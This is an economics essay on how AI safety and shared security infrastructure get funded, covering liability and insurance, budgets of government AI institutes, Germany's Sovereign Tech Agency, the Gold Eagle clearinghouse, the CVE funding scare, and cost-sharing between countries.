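A company that is legally liable for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and so does an insurer that takes on the risk. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. An insurer would expect to pay out $5 million a year and might charge $6 million. If a $1 million test cut the chance to 0.5%, the insurer would save an average of $2.5 million a year, so it could pay for the test itself or give a discount to developers that used it. Premiums would then fund safety work, and if the law required every developer to buy cover, customers would pay for it as they would with a levy.

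Insurers have paid for shared testing before. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894, because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they insured. But when one insurer pays for a published test, its competitors also benefit, so insurers can free-ride too unless they act together.

AI is difficult to insure because many customers use the same model. An insurer might have 10,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If their problems are unrelated, the insurer will almost certainly pay out about $100 million. If one fault in a shared model would hit them all at once, the average is the same, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer owes $10 billion. It must either hold far larger reserves or exclude such losses from the policy. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there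 are few for AI.

Liability gives developers too little reason to spend money on preventing catastrophes, because no company can lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safety measure that halved the risk for $100 million a year would save the public about $500 million a year on average, but it would save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would not buy it.

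A valuation as high as Anthropic's does not solve this, because most of it reflects profits that investors expect in later years, and a catastrophe would probably eliminate those profits.

Requiring developers to carry insurance would help cover losses up to the insured amount. American nuclear operators already have to carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Above that, Congress decides how to compensate the victims. This shared liability gives each operator another reason to care about safety at the others' plants, and it costs them nothing in normal years.

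A shared bill would be much less reliable for AI than for nuclear power, where it works because there are 95 reactors and their owners have steady customers. A handful of frontier developers would face the bill together, perhaps during a panic that had already cut off their funding. A government could make them pay into a fund instead, but at $100 million a year, it would take 160 years, without counting interest, to reach the $16 billion that covers the nuclear industry.

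Payments that companies owe only after an accident also don't fund research beforehand, except by making companies more careful. An insurer that covers at most $500 million gains nothing from preventing losses above that amount. It would gladly pay to test whether a company's AI agents delete databases, because it expects many such claims. It would have little reason to pay for research into a loss of control over AI systems, because it would owe the same $500 million whether the harm came to $1 billion or $1 trillion.

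## Government budgets

A government can pay for safety work that earns nobody a profit. In the liability example, the developer would not buy a measure that cost $100 million a year, even though it would save the public about $500 million. A government could raise the $100 million through taxes and pay for the measure itself.

The textbook case for funding public goods from taxes is that everyone has to pay, so nobody can free-ride by pretending not to want the work. Samuelson's theory implies that a government should keep spending until one more dollar is worth about a dollar in total to its citizens. The total should stay slightly above a dollar, because taxes discourage some work and investment.

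Governments can pay for AI safety work with taxes, but they still have to find out what the work is worth. Groups that want the money have a reason to exaggerate its value, and companies that would face more tests have a reason to play it down. Ministers also get little credit for preventing a disaster.

Other limits come from how governments work. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to people abroad, who pay no tax to the government that funds it. Parliaments usually vote money a year at a time, though a research programme may need five years of funding. A new government may also want to spend the money on something else.

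### What the AI institutes receive

| | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m a year | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary, including before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10m in its latest appropriation | At $250,000 each, the money would pay for 40 people and no computing | Voluntary |
| EU AI Office | About €9m for outside help with testing, in a 2025 call for bids | More than 125 in 2025, across all its duties | A legal right since August 2026 |

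Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, is by far the best funded. It says it tests leading models before and after release, and studies how well safeguards work, how reliably models behave as intended and how people could control models that don't. It has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Anyone can use its testing software, Inspect, for free, so British taxpayers also help foreign testers.

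The institute also pays outside researchers. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million fund for work on threats such as the misuse of AI. The institute's larger Alignment Project has more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and some money from Microsoft, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About a fifth of the money came from OpenAI, which still depends on investors.

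The institute's salaries don't depend on the companies it tests, which is an advantage over testers that sell their services. But no British law requires developers to let it test their models, so a developer that disliked its findings could delay or limit its access to the next model.

The American centre, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. It develops tests and standards and examines models for risks to national security. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked Congress for more funding, says Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources",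 according to FedScoop (2026).

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that a draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. That would be ten times its latest appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could provide less. The draft would also override state AI laws, and opposition to that provision could stop the whole bill from passing.

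Money that Congress has approved can still take a long time to reach an agency's staff. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation (Gates and Szakal, 2026), shows that the executive branch reviews NIST's spending plan after the appropriation becomes law.

CAISI's purpose has also changed with the administration. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The UK institute also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name that year, but kept its alignment research.

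Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office can use the EU's AI Act to demand access to a general-purpose model for testing and have the Commission fine a developer that refuses. Its known budget for outside testing is about an eighth of what the British institute gets in a year, and the office must also enforce the rest of the Act's rules on these models.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

Germany started paying for shared software in October 2022, a year before Britain set up its AI institute. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund invested €23 million in its first two years, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). The Sovereign Tech Agency manages the fund and is a subsidiary of SPRIND, a federal body that backs new technology.

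The agency looks for software that many other systems use, that would do serious damage if it failed, and that lacks the money or people to stay secure. It buys maintenance under public procurement law, much as a city buys road repairs, and the developers can live anywhere. Contracts that specify the work in advance are better suited to fixing known bugs than to an open-ended search for new problems.

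The agency also used German taxpayers' money to fund the 2024 audit that led to the first signs of PHP's October 2026 flaw. The non-profit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund organised the audit, according to the PHP Foundation. Repairing the flaw protected websites all over the world.

The agency's contracts probably increase maintenance work, as its own evaluation found, but its income still depends on German politics. Menhard (2026), in *Kein Moos für Open Source*, reports that experts think the draft 2027 federal budget shows that the government is neglecting its promises on open source. The draft contains little money for open source, and the government has no strategy. Menhard thinks enthusiasm for AI has distracted ministers from making Germany less dependent on foreign technology. An AI boom doesn't necessarily bring more public money for the software that AI runs on.

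### Gold Eagle

The American government started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, in July 2026 in response to the flood of AI-generated bug reports. Anyone can report a flaw to it. It is meant to check the reports, remove duplicates, rank the flaws by importance and help get repairs to users. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

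The White House (2026) says that Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", and the announcement mentions no new money. Taxpayers therefore fund it through agencies' existing budgets. Companies take part voluntarily.

Those existing resources are shrinking. CISA had lost nearly 1,000 staff since January 2025 by the time the administration proposed cutting another $707 million from its budget for the 2027 fiscal year, MeriTalk reports. Reports to Gold Eagle go through a system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the federal government funds. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the disclosure expert Katie Moussouris says that the university's team has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. If 2,000 reports arrived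 each month and each took three hours to check, the team would need about 38 people checking them full-time. The system uses AI to sort reports, which should lower that number.

Experts disagree about whether the government needs to do this. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, thought the government could help by telling people which flaws to fix first and what to do about them. Both work for companies in the same business, and Chainguard runs a rival clearinghouse. Moussouris thought that removing duplicates and checking reports before they reached maintainers would be very useful if Gold Eagle did it well. She also warned that a single store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers.

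At its launch, Gold Eagle also depended on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about flaws. Cybersecurity Dive noted that Congress had extended the law only until the end of September 2026. ClearanceJobs reports the view that Gold Eagle needs funded repair programmes and more support for open-source maintainers. Its announced budget pays for coordination, which could have helped PHP's developers in October, but not for writing patches.

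### The CVE funding scare

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme shows how a shared service can fail when one government pays for it. CVE gives each publicly known software flaw a number that anyone can use for free. The numbers are useful because everybody uses the same ones. If two security tools had different names for the same flaw, a company using both might repair it twice or assume that somebody else had dealt with it.

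The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, has run the cyber vulnerability database programme for 26 years, and the Department of Homeland Security has traditionally renewed its funding every year. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire on the 16th with no renewal in place, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). For about a day, security teams around the world expected the service to stop.

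The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that CISA then used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, until 16 March 2026. MITRE said the agency had found "incremental funding". So the American government could easily afford CVE, and it found the money within about a day once officials looked for it. When FTX collapsed, by contrast, its charity's grantees couldn't recover their money by complaining, because there was none.

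The CVE programme's funding was insecure because of how CISA budgeted for it. Pete Allor, a CVE board member, told CSO Online that CVE used to compete with other projects for leftover money. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say that CVE now has a protected line in CISA's budget. The board heard in January 2026 that funding would not run out in March.

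Nobody outside CISA and MITRE can check how firm this arrangement is. Neither will publish the contract, MITRE has refused to show it to a board member, and a Freedom of Information Act request has gone unanswered. The protected line in CISA's budget is also less secure than it sounds, because officials can change it and the agency is losing staff.

Some members of Congress have proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would put the CVE programme into law. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to work at CISA, explains the amendment for the security company runZero (2026). Any money that Congress voted for CVE would stay available until CISA had spent it, instead of lapsing at the end of the year. CISA would take formal control, and a new board of up to 15 members could include foreign officials. On 30 June the House voted down the rules for debating the defence bill, so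 it did not reach the amendment. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August officials said a law could strengthen the programme's foundation but warned against rigid rules.

CISA has shifted its attention to the quality of the catalogue as the number of flaws surges. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that experts doubted a plan CISA published in September, partly because the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to tell whether the data were improving.

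The scare led others to prepare for the next one. The EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own numbering system, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers to use if the programme faltered. A group of board members and others set up a CVE Foundation to look for ways to depend less on one government. These are sensible precautions, but if Europe and America end up numbering flaws separately, companies will lose part of the benefit of a shared system. Beardsley fears that formal American control would push other countries to set up their own.

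### Cancelled grants and quiet cuts

Grants are even easier to end than a contract such as MITRE's. Invest in Open Infrastructure, a non-profit that tracks funding for the free databases and software that researchers share, reviewed the effects of cancelled American federal grants and closed programmes in its 2026 report. In its *Foreword* (2026), the organisation worries more about cuts that nobody announced. Dozens of universities each dropped a membership fee of $5,000 or $10,000 without knowing what the others were doing, and funding bodies lost officials who knew the field.

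Each university's decision was reasonable in isolation, but together they were free riding. Invest in Open Infrastructure also finds that funders would rather pay for new projects than for the running costs of old ones, and that they fund researchers who use shared services more readily than the services themselves. They all assume that somebody else is covering the basics. AI tests could be neglected in the same way, since a new test makes a better announcement than another year of maintaining an old one. The foreword gives no total for the losses, and it attributes the problem to long-standing habits in many countries as well as to American politics.

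### Tax revenue when AI profits disappear

Public money depends much less on AI companies than most other sources do. If competition pushed AI prices down to cost (Case A), customers would spend the savings on other things, and governments would still collect sales and income taxes. The institutes might need more money, because they would have to test equally capable models from more developers.

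If the rents moved to suppliers (Case B), the American government could tax them. A 21% tax on Nvidia's most recent annual profit would raise at most about $25 billion, and CAISI's $10 million equals less than four hours of that revenue. Taiwan and the Netherlands would collect some tax from companies that make chips and chipmaking machines. Britain has few such companies, but it charges value-added tax on the AI subscriptions its residents buy, whoever earns the profit.

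A collapse (Case C) would cut government revenue as share gains, profits and salaries fell, and it would increase claims for unemployment benefits. After internet shares crashed in 2000, American federal revenue fell by about 12% in three years, partly because of tax cuts. That 12% fall is much smaller than the 80% fall in AI shares in the crash estimate. Britain could still afford its institute, which costs about 5p of every £1,000 the government spends.

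Small programmes are still easy to cut, because few voters would notice. The deepest cuts described here came while AI shares were rising and developers' revenue was multiplying. CISA lost its staff, and CAISI got only $10 million. But Congress doesn't always accept proposed cuts. The administration asked for no money in 2027 for a NIST programme that helps small manufacturers, and a House bill kept it at $175 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The main danger to a government programme is a change of political mood, which an AI crash could cause by making concerns about AI seem less urgent.

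The British and American government institutes together get just under $100 million a year, so their combined budget would have to grow almost sevenfold to replace the $558 million that donors would lose in the middle crash estimate. They could buy more with each dollar in a crash, since laid-off researchers would accept lower salaries and computing power would be cheaper. But a failing developer might stop answering the institutes' requests. Only the EU could threaten a fine, and that would have little effect on a bankrupt company.

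State control (Case D) would give a government both the money and complete access to the models, but the government would then be testing its own product. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. In 1974 Congress split up the commission and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because critics no longer trusted one body to do both jobs. A government that owned an AI developer would need a similar split, or a foreign institute to check its models.

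### Sharing the cost between countries

Countries can free-ride on one another, as companies do. Suppose the harm that the $100 million measure prevents is spread across countries in proportion to the size of their economies. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would save $125 million a year and could justify paying for the whole measure. The EU and China, with about a sixth each, would save roughly $83 million each, so neither would pay alone, though both would gain if they split the cost. Britain, with about 3%, would save $15 million.

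This makes the world a "privileged" group in Olson's sense, but only while the United States is willing to pay. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found the same pattern in NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), where the larger members spent a bigger share of their income on defence. The United States also paid for CVE while the rest of the world used the numbers for free, and nobody else had a budget ready when the contract nearly lapsed.

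Britain's institute seems to contradict this, since Britain pays £66 million a year for work that mostly helps people in other countries. If Britain receives 3% of the benefit, the institute has to prevent about £2.2 billion of expected harm worldwide each year for Britain's share to cover the cost. If a disaster would cost the world a tenth of a year's output, the institute would only need to lower the yearly chance of that disaster by one in 4,000. Britain also gets things that other countries don't, such as an early look at new models and influence over how others test them. These benefits work like Olson's selective incentives.

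A shared fund could spread the cost. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) proposes an EU version of the German agency with at least €350 million over seven years. That is €50 million a year, or about 11 cents for each person in the EU. Germany pays roughly a quarter of the EU's budget, so its share would be about €12.5 million a year, close to the €11.5 million a year it spent alone at first, and the fund would pay for more than four times as much maintenance work. The EU also plans its budget seven years ahead, which would protect the fund from the yearly bargaining that threatened CVE.

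The €350 million figure comes from a feasibility study that OpenForum Europe produced with researchers from the Fraunhofer institute for innovation research and the European University Institute. GitHub helped pay for the study, and its owner, Microsoft, would benefit if European taxpayers paid to maintain software that Microsoft's products use. Taxpayers use the software too, so the fund could still be a good idea, but Microsoft's benefit is a reason to combine it with charges on companies, such as a levy.

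CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is the most encouraging precedent for a larger international arrangement. Its member states have shared its costs since 1954, roughly in proportion to national income. In return, they get benefits that outsiders mostly don't, including contracts for their companies and posts for their scientists. An international AI testing body could similarly give its members full test results and publish only a summary. That would reduce free riding, but it would also keep some useful warnings from countries that couldn't or wouldn't pay.

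A shared budget still shrinks when its largest payer leaves. The United States announced in January 2025 that it would withdraw from the World Health Organization, which then cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The proposed law on CVE would let CISA accept voluntary money from abroad, but would not oblige any contributor to keep paying. An agreement among several governments would be safer if each paid a few years in advance, giving the others time to replace a member that left.
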